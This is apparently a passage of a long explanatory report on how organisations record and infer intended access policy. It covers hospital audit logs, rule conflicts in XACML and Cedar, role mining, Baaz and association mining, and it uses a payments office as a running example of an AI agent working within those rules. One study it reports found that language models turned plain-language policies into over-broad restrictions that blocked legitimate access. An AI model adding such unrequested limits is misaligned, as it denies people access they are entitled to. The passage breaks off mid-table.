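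In their system, an explanation is a chain of matching entries that starts with the patient in the log, passes through other tables and ends with the employee who opened the record. "The patient had an appointment with someone" doesn't qualify, because nothing connects that appointment to this employee. A template is a general pattern for such explanations, such as "the patient had an appointment with the person who opened the record". The software builds progressively longer templates, drops any that account for less than 1% of the accesses, and proposes the rest to an administrator. It can drop a template early because adding conditions never makes a template explain more accesses. From six days of data it proposed 277 templates, few enough to review by hand.

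Fabbri and LeFevre tested this on a week of logs from the University of Michigan Health System, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 employees to the records of 124,000 patients. Four simple templates explained 90% of accesses. One of them, that the same person had opened the same record before, covered most of the log. The other three (an appointment, a visit or a document involving the employee) explained only about 11% of accesses in which an employee opened a record for the first time. Yet about 75% of these first accesses concerned a patient who had such an event with somebody.

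The gap arose largely because appointments list the doctor but not the nurse. To fill it, the researchers inferred teams from the log by linking employees who opened the same records, giving less weight to records that many people had opened. One group matched the cancer centre. Another was psychiatric care, and included medical students on rotation there that week. With these teams, the system explained over 94% of all accesses on the last day.

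To check for spurious explanations, they mixed the real log with an equally large fake one that paired employees and patients at random. When they used only appointments, visits and documents, about 93% of the first accesses that the teams explained were real. Adding laboratory, medication and radiology records increased the number of explained accesses but reduced the share that were real to 66%.

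Real snoopers are harder to catch than random pairs. They look up neighbours, colleagues and celebrities, and if the patient has an appointment with someone on the snooper's team, the system will explain the access. Once a snooper has opened a record, the system will explain every later visit as a repeat. It can also fail to explain legitimate accesses, such as those by nurses who insert drips all over the hospital, because these nurses seldom appear in a patient's appointments. If 6% of 4.5 million weekly accesses were unexplained, about 270,000 would need investigating.

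An agent could use the same method before it acts, by searching for a record that connects its task to the resource it is about to access. In the payments office, this would catch a change of bank details that nobody had requested. It might miss the forged invoice, because the invoice names the supplier, gives a new account number and lists Ben as the clerk who entered it, which is enough to connect the supplier to Ben. To catch the forgery, the office would have to require a better reason for the change, such as a note that someone had phoned the supplier on a number already on file.

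### When an action is "for" a purpose

A recorded reason shows that an access could have been legitimate. Many privacy rules require more than this and allow an access only for a particular purpose, such as treatment or billing. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) argues that access systems usually treat such purposes as labels without any meaning. Such a system can check that the label "treatment" permits the access, but not whether the access has anything to do with treating someone.

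*On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) defines an action as being for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose. Its example is a hospital physician who takes an X-ray and sends it to a private practice for a special test. The physician owns the practice, so the motive could be diagnosis or profit. If the X-ray already showed what was wrong, the test added nothing to the diagnosis, so it wasn't for that purpose.

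An action can be for a purpose without being necessary to it. If a physician needs a second opinion and either of two specialists could give it, sending the record to one of them is still for diagnosis, even though the physician could have chosen the other. The test is whether the plan would still reach its goal if that action were removed and the rest left unchanged. An action can also be for a purpose it fails to achieve, as when a diagnostic test is inconclusive.

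The formal version uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of planning under uncertainty. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a score for how well each action in each state serves the purpose. A person who pursues only that purpose picks a plan that maximises

E[Σ γⁱρᵢ],

where ρᵢ is the score at step i and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. Tschantz and colleagues also exclude plans with redundant actions that leave the total unchanged. An auditor works out all the best plans and compares them with the log. If none of them contains the action, it wasn't for that purpose. If one does, the auditor still can't be sure, because the same behaviour might have had another motive. The method can therefore prove that someone broke a rule such as "only for treatment". With a rule such as "not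 for marketing", it can clear someone but can't convict them.

An example with invented figures shows what the definition requires of an agent. Suppose the office scores a correctly paid invoice as 1 and a payment to a thief as −10, and the supplier's new account number has a 95% chance of being genuine. Changing the details and paying at once scores 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 on average. Phoning the supplier first, and paying only if the number is genuine, scores 0.95 minus perhaps 0.05 for the delay, or 0.90. The best plan therefore includes the phone call, and an agent that skipped it would not be acting for the purpose of clearing invoices, even if it meant well. If a theft scored only −0.5, paying at once would score 0.925 and become the best plan.

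The verdict thus depends on scores that someone has to supply. A permission table contains none, and a review threshold at most hints at how bad the office considers a wrong payment. The definition also counts against honest people who choose the second-best option, because it assumes that they plan perfectly and that the auditor's model of their situation is right. Mixed motives are the hardest case. The physician may have wanted both a diagnosis and a fee, and Tschantz and colleagues found that when one plan serves several purposes, it can be hard to tell which one a given action was for.

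## When access rules contradict each other

The payments office's permission table can't both allow and forbid the same action, because its entries only allow actions. Moffett and Sloman (1994), in *Policy Conflict Analysis in Distributed System Management*, note that allowing an action twice causes no conflict. Contradictions become possible once a policy also includes rules that forbid actions, which are useful for making exceptions. OASIS (2013), the standards body that publishes the policy language XACML, gives the example of a company that shows unpublished financial data to every vice president except Joe, whose title is ceremonial and who tends to be indiscreet.

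Access rules that contradict each other often have several authors. According to OASIS, the IT, personnel, legal and finance departments of a large company may each manage part of the security policy, and staff configure each system separately. OASIS considers it virtually impossible to get a single view of the whole policy, so the legal department may never notice that it has forbidden something the finance department allows.

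Rules also stay in force after the circumstances they were written for have changed. In another OASIS example, everyone in an engineering department except the secretaries may change the source code. The department then merges with one that calls its secretaries "administrative assistants", and those assistants gain access that nobody meant to give them. If someone later bans administrative assistants from changing the code but leaves the old rule in place, the two rules will contradict each other.

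### Types of conflict

Moffett and Sloman separate rules that allow or forbid an action from rules that require or discourage it. An action happens only if someone has both a reason to start it and permission to carry it out. Two rules can conflict only if they overlap, meaning they share some people or resources. The main types of conflict all have equivalents in the payments office.

| Type of conflict | Example |
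|---|---|
| Permission and prohibition | One rule lets finance staff change bank details, and another forbids clerks to |
| Requirement and prohibition | Ben must correct wrong supplier details within a day, but may not change them |
| Priorities | Two rules require payments this week, and there is only enough cash for one |
| Duties | Dee can change a supplier's account number and then approve a payment to it |
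| Interests | Eli approves payments to a supplier and also keeps that supplier's books |
| Multiple managers | Dee has to keep a supplier's account open while Eli has to freeze it for a check |
| Self-management | Dee approves her own expenses |

Software can find the first two types without any information about what the actions mean, because the same person, action and resource appear in both rules. Finding the others requires knowledge of the work. For example, a program can't flag changing an account number and approving a payment as a dangerous combination unless somebody has listed it as one.

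The conflict an agent is most likely to run into is between a requirement and a prohibition, since its instructions require things that its permissions may not cover. Standard deontic logic rules this case out, but Moffett and Sloman allow for it because organisations commonly set goals before they arrange the means. At best, they write, the conflict is temporary, as when a reorganisation is half complete. An agent that is refused access therefore shouldn't conclude that its instruction was a mistake.

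They don't count the reverse case as a conflict. Managers often have powers they are not supposed to use yet, like Eli's power to approve payments when Dee is away.

### One clerk, two rules

Suppose the finance department writes a rule that lets its staff change suppliers' bank details, and the compliance office writes one that forbids clerks from doing so. Ben is a clerk in the finance department, so both rules apply to him. Only the permission applies to Dee, who is a manager there.

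In XACML, whoever sets up the policy picks a combining algorithm, which turns the results of several rules into one decision. Deny-overrides refuses a request if any applicable rule prohibits it, permit-overrides allows it if any applicable rule permits it, and first-applicable uses the first rule in the list that applies. Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has only one method. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* explains that a prohibition always overrides a permission and that the order of the rules makes no difference.

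| Method | Can Ben change bank details? | Can Dee? |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | no | yes |
| Permit-overrides | yes | yes |
| First-applicable, permission listed first | yes | yes |
| First-applicable, prohibition listed first | no | yes |
| Cedar | no | yes |

XACML 3.0 has another method, only-one-applicable, for combining whole policies. If the two departments' rules were in separate policies, this method would return "Indeterminate" for Ben, reporting the clash instead of resolving it. OASIS removed the method from its 2024 draft of XACML 4.0.

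### Whether the combining method expresses a wish

Neither department's wishes change from one row of the table to the next, but Ben's access does. The system's decisions therefore reflect the combining method as well as what the departments want. None of these methods counts votes. With five departments, one permission would be enough to give Ben access under permit-overrides, and one prohibition would be enough to refuse him under deny-overrides, even if the other four departments disagreed.

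An agent that sees only the outcome of a request needs to know the method for combining rules to interpret it. Under deny-overrides, a successful request means that somebody allowed the action and no applicable rule forbids it. Under permit-overrides, it means only that somebody allowed the action, and several other rules may forbid it. A refusal under permit-overrides means that no applicable rule allows the action, whereas deny-overrides can refuse a request that any number of rules allow.

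But the organisation also chose the method, and that choice may be evidence of what it wants. OASIS describes deny-overrides as intended for cases where refusals should take priority, and *Combining algorithms*, documentation from the software vendor Axiomatics, describes permit-overrides as intended for cases where permissions should. AWS illustrates Cedar with a photo-sharing company. If Jane accidentally shares a private photo of a receipt with her friend Alice, a company-wide prohibition still stops Alice from seeing it. The company wanted its own rule to override its users' mistakes. The payments office might similarly prefer delaying a legitimate payment to losing money on a wrongful one.

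This is a fair point about the office's general attitude to risk, but weak evidence about Ben. Whoever chose the method chose it for every rule at once, probably before anyone knew these two would clash. Or nobody may have chosen it, since an office that adopts Cedar for its speed also gets the rule that prohibitions override permissions.

Sometimes the supplier wrote the rule that prevails. Redpanda's *Manage Access Policies* describes a platform for AI agents that uses Cedar and comes with a rule that prohibits agents from creating or revoking credentials. Customers can't edit this rule, and any rule they write to permit these actions has no effect. When the platform refuses an agent's attempt, the refusal reflects Redpanda's judgement, regardless of what the customer wanted.

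### What software can prove about a set of rules

Analysis software can at least find such clashes before they affect anyone. It translates the rules into a logical formula and gives this to a solver, a program that either finds values that make the formula true or proves that there are none. When prohibitions win, a system with permissions P₁ to Pₘ and prohibitions F₁ to Fₙ allows a request if

(P₁ ∨ … ∨ Pₘ) ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₙ).

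If f means "works in finance" and c means "is a clerk", the rules on bank details reduce to f ∧ ¬c. To check whether any clerk could change the details, the solver searches for a case of (f ∧ ¬c) ∧ c. None can exist, so no clerk can change the details, including clerks nobody thought to test. The rules overlap because f ∧ c is possible, as in Ben's case. The permission still has an effect because f ∧ ¬c is possible, as in Dee's case. If everyone in finance had to be a clerk, the permission would be unreachable, meaning it could never grant anyone access.

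AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents free tools that run checks of this kind. They find permissions that another permission makes redundant, conditions that nobody could meet, and permissions that a prohibition cancels completely. They can also compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, one rule lets people view photos they own and any image that isn't private. A developer splits it into a permission for owners, a permission for images and a prohibition on private files. The comparison shows that the new version allows less, which is easy to miss. The prohibition also stops owners from viewing their own private photos. When the developer removes the prohibition and excludes private files from the image permission instead, the tool proves that the old and new versions are equivalent.

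Amazon uses such analysis in an internal service that examines several types of AWS policy together and handles about two million requests a week (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025, *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*). In a sample of one million requests, it answered 99% within 349 milliseconds. One security team's tool uses the service to find everyone whose permissions give them access to highly sensitive customer data, such as payment and health records. Before proposed company-wide limits take effect, another tool checks whether they would allow access that should be denied or block access that an application needs.

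The policies have to be analysed together because checking them one at a time can give the wrong answer. In an example from Barnett and colleagues, a role called Ace requests access to files that belong to a different AWS account. The policy on the files allows access by Ace's account but doesn't mention Ace, while Ace's own policy allows Ace to read the files. Neither policy is enough on its own, but together they are, because the account can pass its access on to Ace.

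Barnett and colleagues also tested their model on about 1,500 combinations of policies, and it agreed with the real system every time. But a program they had written from AWS's public documentation missed two unusual cases. AWS has since changed the documentation. An agent that had learned the rules for combining policies from the earlier documentation could have made the same mistakes.

Software can also prove whether outsiders have access. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* describes a service that does this with Zelkova, the tool Barnett and colleagues built theirs on. Somebody still has to decide who counts as an outsider. D'Antoni (2024), in *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control*, calls the definition of "public" the central design decision in a related AWS safeguard, because the definition has to be mathematically precise and match what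 customers understand by the word.

None of these tools can decide which author was right. In the photo example, the software reported that the two versions differed, but a person had to know that owners should be able to see their own photos. In the payments office, it could prove that the two rules overlap for clerks who work in finance. It would report the same overlap whether the finance department forgot to exclude clerks or the compliance office forgot that clerks sometimes correct typing errors. Statistical methods might show that Ben's access is unusual for a clerk, but someone may have granted it deliberately.

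### When the people themselves disagree

Asking the people who wrote the rules may not resolve the contradiction either. Suppose Ben believes the supplier's new account number is genuine and wants the agent to enter it. Dee wants the supplier paid today and doesn't mind who makes the change. The compliance office insists that clerks not be involved in the change and that someone phone the supplier first. Until the organization decides whose answer counts, it has no single intended policy on this point for an agent to discover.

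Some organisations rank their rules in advance. Moffett and Sloman describe a US Department of Defense scheme in which mandatory prohibitions override permissions that people grant at their discretion, and those permissions override the default refusal. If the compliance office's rules are mandatory in this sense, the agent must not change the details through Ben's account, even if Dee wants it to. Seniority is a less reliable guide, because a senior manager who has delegated something is normally expected not to interfere unless the subordinate fails. An order from Dee's boss therefore doesn't automatically outrank one from Dee.

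A ranking like this determines what the agent may do, but not what it should try to achieve. The compliance office probably doesn't care which supplier gets paid first, and Dee can't waive the phone call. Often both can have what they want if someone phones the supplier and Dee then changes the details herself. The conflict is harder if nobody can reach the supplier before the payment is due. If the agent waits, it in effect sides with the compliance office. The best argument for waiting is that the office can still pay late but may never recover money sent to a thief.

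The agent can still do a lot without choosing between the two rules. It can enter the missing invoices, list the bounced payments and prepare the change of details without submitting it. It can also tell Dee and the compliance office which rules conflict, who wrote them and when the payment is due.

To do that, an agent has to know why the system refused. On Redpanda's platform, the error message for most blocked actions identifies the prohibition that applied, and a different message appears when no rule allows the action. But when the platform refuses a request to run an agent, the message gives neither the policy nor the reason. An agent that received this message while trying to call another agent couldn't tell whether someone had meant to prohibit the call or had forgotten to allow it.

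An office can prevent some of these disputes by deciding in advance whose instructions apply. In an example from Moffett and Sloman, two security administrators have the same powers, but the backup refers requests to the primary and acts only when the primary is unavailable. People can leave such an arrangement unspoken, but it has to be written down for automated managers. The payments office could tell its agent to follow Eli's instructions only when Dee is away. That wouldn't resolve a dispute between Dee and the compliance office, because compliance's job includes objecting to what managers want. For those disputes, the payments office would also have to name someone who can overrule either of them.

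## Recovering intended policy from who has access to what

The six people in the payments office could settle such disputes in a meeting, but a large company can't ask somebody about every permission, and it may have no written policy to check. Das and colleagues found none in the organisations where they tried Baaz, their program for finding mistaken permissions. Policy mining tries to fill this gap by deriving general rules from existing permissions. Its main use is to save administrators from writing every rule again by hand when they move to a new system, as Nobi, Gupta and colleagues explain in *Machine Learning in Access Control* (2022). An agent could also treat the mined rules as an estimate of what the organisation intends. The quality of that estimate depends mostly on how the method handles permissions that don't fit the pattern.

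### Finding the roles behind a table

Role mining splits the access matrix into two smaller tables, one that gives people roles and one that gives roles permissions. Write xᵢd = 1 if person i has permission d, zᵢₖ = 1 if person i has role k, and uₖd = 1 if role k includes permission d. The two tables reproduce the matrix if

xᵢd = 1 exactly when zᵢₖ = uₖd = 1 for at least one role k.

Most algorithms treat this as a compression problem, searching for the fewest roles that reproduce the matrix or for the closest fit with a fixed number of roles. Frank, Buhmann and Basin (2012), in *Role Mining with Probabilistic Models*, object that the resulting roles are often artificial and match nobody's job, and that compression tends to carry existing mistakes into the new system.

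The payments office has six people and five permissions, so its matrix has 30 cells. Reproducing all of them takes at least four roles, and this set does it:

| Mined role | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| View and enter invoices | Ana, Ben, Cai |
| View invoices and approve payments | Dee, Eli, Fay |
| Change bank details | Ben, Dee, Eli |
| Read the audit log | Fay |

The roles now include both over-grants, so Ben looks like one of three people whose job includes changing bank details. With only three roles, for clerks, managers and auditors, the fit is worse by two cells, which are the two over-grants.

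Frank and colleagues would rather infer the roles that most probably gave rise to the matrix. They assume that such roles exist, that the roles reflect the organisation's work and security policy, and that the matrix also contains an unknown number of exceptions. In one of their models, each cell has a probability ε of being an exception, in which case a weighted coin decides whether it contains a grant (with probability r). Otherwise the cell follows from the person's roles. If those roles would produce the grant with probability s, the probability that an observed grant is an exception is

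εr / (εr + (1 − ε)s).

Suppose ε is 0.05, r is 0.5, and the clerk's role would include changing bank details with probability 0.01. Then the probability that Ben's permission is an exception is 0.025/0.0345, or about 72%.

The true roles are usually unknown, so Frank and colleagues tested their models by prediction. They hid some users, learned roles from the rest, gave each hidden user the roles of the most similar remaining user, and counted the permissions those roles wrongly granted or omitted. Their models predicted well on a wide range of company data, while how well other methods did varied with the dataset.

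However, Frank and colleagues point out that no role miner, even one that predicts well, can tell an error from a deliberate exception without further information. The 72% is only the probability that Ben's permission doesn't come from the clerk's role.

### Mining rules about attributes

In *Mining Attribute-based Access Control Policies*, Xu and Stoller (2013) presented what they believed to be the first algorithm for mining attribute-based rules. It needs the existing permissions and some facts about each person and resource, such as job title or department.

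The algorithm picks a permission that no rule covers yet, called a seed, and writes a narrow rule for it from the facts about the people and the resource. It then tries to generalise the rule by replacing particular values with a relationship. A rule about computer science staff and computer science transcripts, for example, might become a rule that the person's department must match the transcript's. The broader rule survives only if it grants nothing beyond the existing permissions. Once the rules cover every permission, the algorithm merges similar ones and drops unnecessary conditions, subject to the same test. Finally, it selects rules in order of quality, which is roughly

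(permissions the rule covers that no selected rule covers) / (length of the rule).

Short rules that account for many permissions therefore come first.

Suppose job title is the only fact the office records about its staff. The rule "clerks may enter invoices" covers three grants. No rule about job titles can let Ben change bank details without also letting Ana and Cai do so, so the algorithm has to name Ben, which hints that his permission is odd. But Fay is the only auditor, so "managers and auditors may approve payments" fits the matrix perfectly. The algorithm would turn her leftover permission into a general rule, and the next auditor hired would be able to approve payments too.

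Xu and Stoller added a way to detect errors. If only low-quality rules cover a permission, the program reports it as a suspected over-grant. If a rule would be valid except for a few missing permissions, the program reports those permissions as suspected under-grants. An administrator sets the thresholds for "low-quality" and "a few", perhaps by guessing that 3% of permissions are wrong.

Xu and Stoller tested the algorithm on small policies they had written for a university, a hospital and a project-management office. It recovered all three exactly after they prevented it from dropping the type of resource from a rule. They then planted errors and measured the overlap between planted and reported errors, where 1 is a perfect match. The average overlap was at least 0.94 for over-grants and at least 0.63 for under-grants.

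These figures probably overstate how well the method would work in a real office. The researchers planted the errors at random, so few would fit a simple rule the way Fay's error does. They also chose the thresholds that gave the best match to the planted errors, as a substitute for an experienced administrator's judgment. They would have preferred to test on real policies but knew of no suitable public ones. Nobi and colleagues still listed this shortage as an open problem nine years later.

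### Comparing people with their colleagues

Baaz uses three steps to look for people whose access differs slightly from that of their colleagues. It doesn't write a new policy.

The first step, matrix reduction, groups all objects that exactly the same people can access. Each group becomes a summary statement, such as "Dee, Eli and Fay can approve payments". Baaz drops any statement about only one person, because there is nobody to compare that person with.

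Group mapping compares these statements with a separate list of groups, such as email lists or reporting lines. It assumes that members of a group should have the same access and that people outside the matching groups should not have it. For each set of people U in a summary statement, Baaz looks for the combination of groups C that minimises

|C| + |T|,

where |C| is the number of groups and T is the set of people in U whom those groups leave out. If T is less than half of U, Baaz suggests that the people in T may not need the access. If a matching group has a few members without the access, Baaz suggests that they may need it.

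Suppose the payments office has one list of clerks (Ana, Ben and Cai) and one of managers (Dee and Eli). Baaz treats each permission as an object and gives each suggestion to remove access a priority of 1 − |T|/|U|.

| Permission | Who has it | Matching groups | Left out | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View invoices | All six | Clerks, managers | Fay | 0.83 |
| Enter invoices | Ana, Ben, Cai | Clerks | – | – |
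| Approve payments | Dee, Eli, Fay | Managers | Fay | 0.67 |
| Change bank details | Ben, Dee, Eli | Managers | Ben | 0.67 |

Baaz finds both over-grants. It also flags Fay's permission to view invoices as possibly unnecessary, but she needs it to audit them. Baaz gives this false alarm the highest priority because one person out of six is more anomalous than one out of three.

The result also depends on the size of the office. If Eli left, Fay would be one of two people who can approve payments, and Ben one of two who can change bank details. Each would then be exactly half of the set rather than less than half, so Baaz would stop reporting them. Administrators can change the threshold, but Das and colleagues warn that a higher one may also produce more false alarms.

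The third step, object clustering, compares summary statements with each other and looks for small differences. It needs no list of groups. If ten people can open the same 100 files and an eleventh can open only 99 of them, the eleventh may be missing a permission. This works only where the same pattern recurs across many objects. In the payments office it would find nothing, because every statement covers a single permission.

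### What Baaz found on real systems

Das and colleagues installed Baaz on a file server that held their organisation's confidential documents, and used 237 email lists as the groups. Matrix reduction turned 105,682 directories into 39 summary statements. Baaz then found 10 security problems that gave seven people improper access to 1,639 directories, and the administrator fixed them at once. It also found eight cases of missing access. One administrator who saw Baaz's reports said, "I didn't even know these folks had access!"

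An administrator or the resource's owner gives each suggestion one of three verdicts. "Valid" means the permission should change. "Invalid" means the suggestion is wrong, and Baaz leaves it out of later reports. "Intentional exception" means somebody wants the unusual access for now, as when an employee keeps access to documents from a previous role during a handover. Baaz keeps reporting these exceptions because the reason for them may lapse.

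The researchers also tried Baaz on a server of shared web pages, and on the email lists themselves, which they compared with reporting lines. These are the verdicts on the suggestions from group mapping:

| Permissions checked | Groups | Remove access: valid | Exception | Invalid | Add access: valid | Exception | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File server | Email lists | 10 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
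| Web pages | Email lists | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Email lists | Reporting lines | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 27 |

On the file server, 18 of 19 suggestions were valid, but only 12 of 51 were valid for the email lists. There were only 11 reporting groups, each a manager and the people who report to them, so the access of anyone who worked with another team could look like a mistake. Choosing the groups means deciding who ought to have the same access, and an agent that chose badly would be wrong most of the time. Object clustering was less reliable. On the file server it found seven of the same 10 security problems, but all nine of its suggestions to add access were wrong.

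To find what Baaz had missed, the researchers examined 276 directories on the file server and asked the owners whether anyone should lose or gain access. This turned up five more problems, so Baaz had found 18 of at least 23. It missed two because it couldn't read a private email list. In the other three, no group matched, and the two people involved made up more than half of a set of three.

Asking the owners took two days, while checking Baaz's suggestions took about an hour. Baaz therefore helps mainly by saving time, since it picks out a few permissions worth asking the owners about.

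The verdicts may be more useful to an agent than the matrix. During Ben's one-off job, his permission to change bank details would have been an intentional exception. Now that the job is over, Baaz's suggestion to remove the permission would be valid. The suggestion would be invalid if the office had put Ben in charge of supplier records. The matrix is the same in all three cases. A dated verdict records what a responsible person answered when asked, which is close to the definition of intended policy.

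### Consistency without correctness

Das and colleagues say that Baaz checks whether permissions are consistent, because without a written policy it can't check whether they are correct. *Understanding policy intent and misconfigurations from implementations*, a 2011 sequel by Naldurg, Bhagwan and Das, proves that repeated use of Baaz eventually produces a stable result. For group mapping, the paper argues that accepting a suggestion makes the people with access match the groups more closely, so the suggestion disappears and no new one replaces it. Rejected suggestions don't return either. The list of suggestions can only get shorter, so it must eventually stop changing.

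Object clustering is more complicated. A correction can merge two summary statements into a larger one, which may differ slightly from a third and so lead to new suggestions. But every correction leaves fewer statements, so this process also has to end. In practice, it took two or three rounds.

The proof assumes that the groups and thresholds stay fixed, and that permissions change only when someone accepts a suggestion. Offices rarely meet these conditions, which is part of why Baaz is useful. When an employee took a new role and joined new email lists, Baaz found a missing file-server permission within a second.

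The proof holds even if the groups or the administrator's decisions are wrong. If an administrator accepted all three suggestions for the payments office, Fay could no longer see the invoices she has to audit, and Baaz would report no further problems. Naldurg and colleagues write that the summary statements capture their organisations' policies faithfully. That claim therefore depends on the people who checked the suggestions.

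An error that a whole group shares is harder to find, because it looks like policy. Suppose the administrator gives the right verdicts and removes the two over-grants. Baaz's summary would then list Dee and Eli as able to approve payments and change bank details, which matches the list of managers exactly. Even if the office had never noticed the risk in that combination, Baaz would not report it, because both managers have the same access.

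The same limit applies to newer methods. *Lost in Permissions* (2026) studied more than 8,000 apps for Microsoft 365, which can ask for access to a company's emails, files and calendars. It grouped the apps by what they claimed to do and looked for unusual permissions within each group. The more anomalous apps also tended to request riskier permissions, so they are a sensible place for administrators to start. But the study also found that excessive access is common, and if most calendar apps ask to read email, another that does so won't look unusual. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025) notes that such methods detect only the mistakes that break a pattern of similar people having similar access.

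### Language models as miners

An agent might skip these algorithms and look for the pattern itself. More and Sural tested this in *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* (2025), using matrices they generated from known rules. They gave language models each matrix and the attributes of each person and resource, and asked for a short set of rules that would reproduce the access. On five matrices of 15 people and 15 resources, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect, while ChatGPT did poorly on three.

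All the set-ups had trouble with larger matrices. More and Sural scored each answer, with 1 meaning that the model's rules grant exactly the original access. When prompted to reason step by step, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.00 at 1,000 cells, 0.70 at 2,000 and 0.36 at 4,000. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash was more erratic, scoring 0.42 at 1,500 cells, 0.98 at 2,000 and 0.24 at 5,000. At 4,000 cells, 77% of the access granted by Gemini 2.5 Pro's rules was absent from the original matrix. An agent that relied on those rules would greatly overestimate what people are allowed to do.

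The models did best when each line of the input gave one person, one resource, their attributes and the decision. They were less reliable with a list of who could access each resource, although that is how many systems store permissions.

These models are now more than a year old, and an agent could run a mining program instead of working out the rules itself. More and Sural suggest a similar division of labour, in which an algorithm finds a correct set of rules and a language model simplifies it. A better model still wouldn't settle what policy was intended. The test measured whether a model can find the rules behind a generated matrix with no mistakes, but real matrices contain permissions like Ben's and Fay's.

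### Checking written rules against permissions

Some proposed systems combine mined rules with a trained model that decides the requests the rules don't cover, and add a hand-written list of requests to always refuse. In *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026) found problems with both the mined rules and the hand-written list.

Mined policies normally decide every possible request, because they deny by default any request that no rule matches. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati built a miner similar to Xu and Stoller's, and it reproduced the permitted access fairly well on three of four public policies. On those three, its rules matched only 2% to 5% of possible requests, and the default refused the rest. A mined policy therefore doesn't show an agent which refusals to ask about.

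The written refusals were often wrong. One of the researchers and three Claude 5.5 models read plain-language descriptions of the policies and turned the restrictions into precise rules. The models couldn't see the formal policies. The researchers then checked every possible request to see whether the new rules would refuse anything the formal policies allowed. The last two columns give the share of allowed requests that each writer's full list of rules would have blocked in the two policies with explicit restrictions.

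| Writer | Restrictions that blocked allowed access | Blocked, document-management policy | Blocked, workforce policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | 16 of 23 | 52% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 of 36 | 16% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 38 | 27% | 59% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23 of 35 | 70% | 78% |

The usual cause was misreading the word "only". One description says that only members of the sales department can send, view and search invoices, but a later rule lets auditors read them too. The restriction applied to one part of the policy, but all four writers applied it too broadly. A different rule allowed 97% of the permitted requests that the faulty restrictions would have blocked. At the other extreme, 12 of the models' 113 rules applied to no request, so they would have looked like safeguards but had no effect.

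An agent that reads a staff handbook could easily make the same mistakes, and comparing its reading with the actual permissions would catch many of them. The check took about a tenth of a second for all the author's rules. But the study treats the formal policies as correct by definition, and the payments office can't assume that its permissions are correct. If its handbook states that only managers approve payments, the check will find that Fay can also approve them and reject the handbook's rule as too strict. Here the rule is right and Fay's permission is left over from her old job, so the agent would need to show Dee both and ask which one is out of date.

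## Recovering intended policy from records of use

To find out whether Fay's permission or the handbook is out of date, Dee could start with the payments log. If Fay last approved a payment the week before she became the auditor, her permission is probably left over. If she approved one yesterday, either the handbook is out of date or somebody is ignoring it.

Unlike a permission table, a log records who used which access, when and how often. But it doesn't show access that the organisation wants people to have and that they haven't needed yet, such as Eli's permission to cover for Dee. Any method that derives rules from a log therefore has to allow some access that the log doesn't contain, and deciding how much is the hard part.

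### Predicting which doors people will need

In a door-lock study published in 2011, Bauer and colleagues tried to find missing permissions before the gaps locked anyone out. Their log covered 10,911 attempts by 29 users to open 25 doors with their phones. Users could also grant each other access by phone, so the researchers could see how users had dealt with missing permissions.

They used association rule mining, which looks for things that tend to occur together. Each user has a record of the doors they have opened, and the program searches these records for rules such as "people who open Bob's office also open the lab". A rule's support is the share of all users who have opened every door in the rule. Its confidence is the share of users meeting the rule's condition who have also opened the door it predicts. Suppose ten of the 29 users have opened Bob's office and six of those ten have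 also opened the lab. The support is 6/29, or 0.21, and the confidence is 6/10, or 0.6. The program would predict that the other four should also have access to the lab, and ask somebody in charge of the lab whether they should.

Some patterns result only from the building's layout. If an outside door is close to a professor's office, the people who use it may largely be that professor's students. The program might then prompt the professor to give office access to everyone who comes in that way. To remove rules based on such patterns, the program raises a rule's score when an owner accepts a prediction, lowers the score when the owner refuses, and drops rules that score too low. It keeps these scores for pairs of doors, so a refusal also counts against other rules that link the same two doors.

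Bauer and colleagues tested this by replaying the log, making new predictions after each event, and comparing them with the owners' questionnaire answers about intended access. With a minimum confidence of 0.4 and a minimum support of 0.03, the program found 58% of the access that owners intended but nobody had yet used. A support of 0.03 is one person in 29, so one user's movements could be enough to support a rule. This part of the test also used the questionnaire answers in place of feedback from real owners, who would probably be less consistent.

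In a fuller simulation, the program asked at most two people about each prediction, choosing them mainly by who had helped with similar requests before. The number of accesses delayed by a missing permission fell by 43%, while the total time users spent on the system stayed about the same. These results assume that owners would have replied in time, which seems reasonable because they had more than a day to do so for 75% of the correct predictions.

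Requiring higher confidence kept improving the predictions of whom owners would let in, but predictions of which doors people would go on to open were best at a confidence of about 0.65 and got worse above that. The log was therefore a better guide to what people are allowed to do than to what they will do, and an agent could not infer from it what anyone wanted Bob to do in the lab.

The method can only suggest adding access, which would be risky in the payments office. Suppose that Dee and Eli have each changed bank details and approved payments. Ben has also changed bank details, so two of the three people who have changed them have also approved payments. That gives a confidence of 0.67, and the program would suggest letting Ben approve payments. Access he should not have had would become evidence for giving him more, and he could then redirect a payment and approve it himself. Dee would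 presumably refuse the suggestion, but she would have to notice the problem herself.

### Predictions of access that people already have

Seven of the building's outer doors were open to every user from the start. If someone hadn't yet used one of them, the 2011 evaluation gave the program credit for predicting that they should have access, although there was no gap to fix. The 58% therefore overstates how many real gaps the program found.

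Bauer, Liang and colleagues (2012), in *Discovering Access-Control Misconfigurations*, corrected this, using 1,113 days of records from a system with 38 users and 35 resources. When someone opened a door, the system often recorded the group membership or delegation that let them in. The researchers worked out what else this information implied the person could open, and stopped counting those permissions as discoveries. They measured benefit, the share of the intended policy that the program's useful predictions uncovered, and accuracy, the share of its predictions that were right once they had removed the redundant ones. These are the results at one typical setting:

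| Treatment of access that the system already allows | Benefit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as a discovery | 39.5% | 79.1% |
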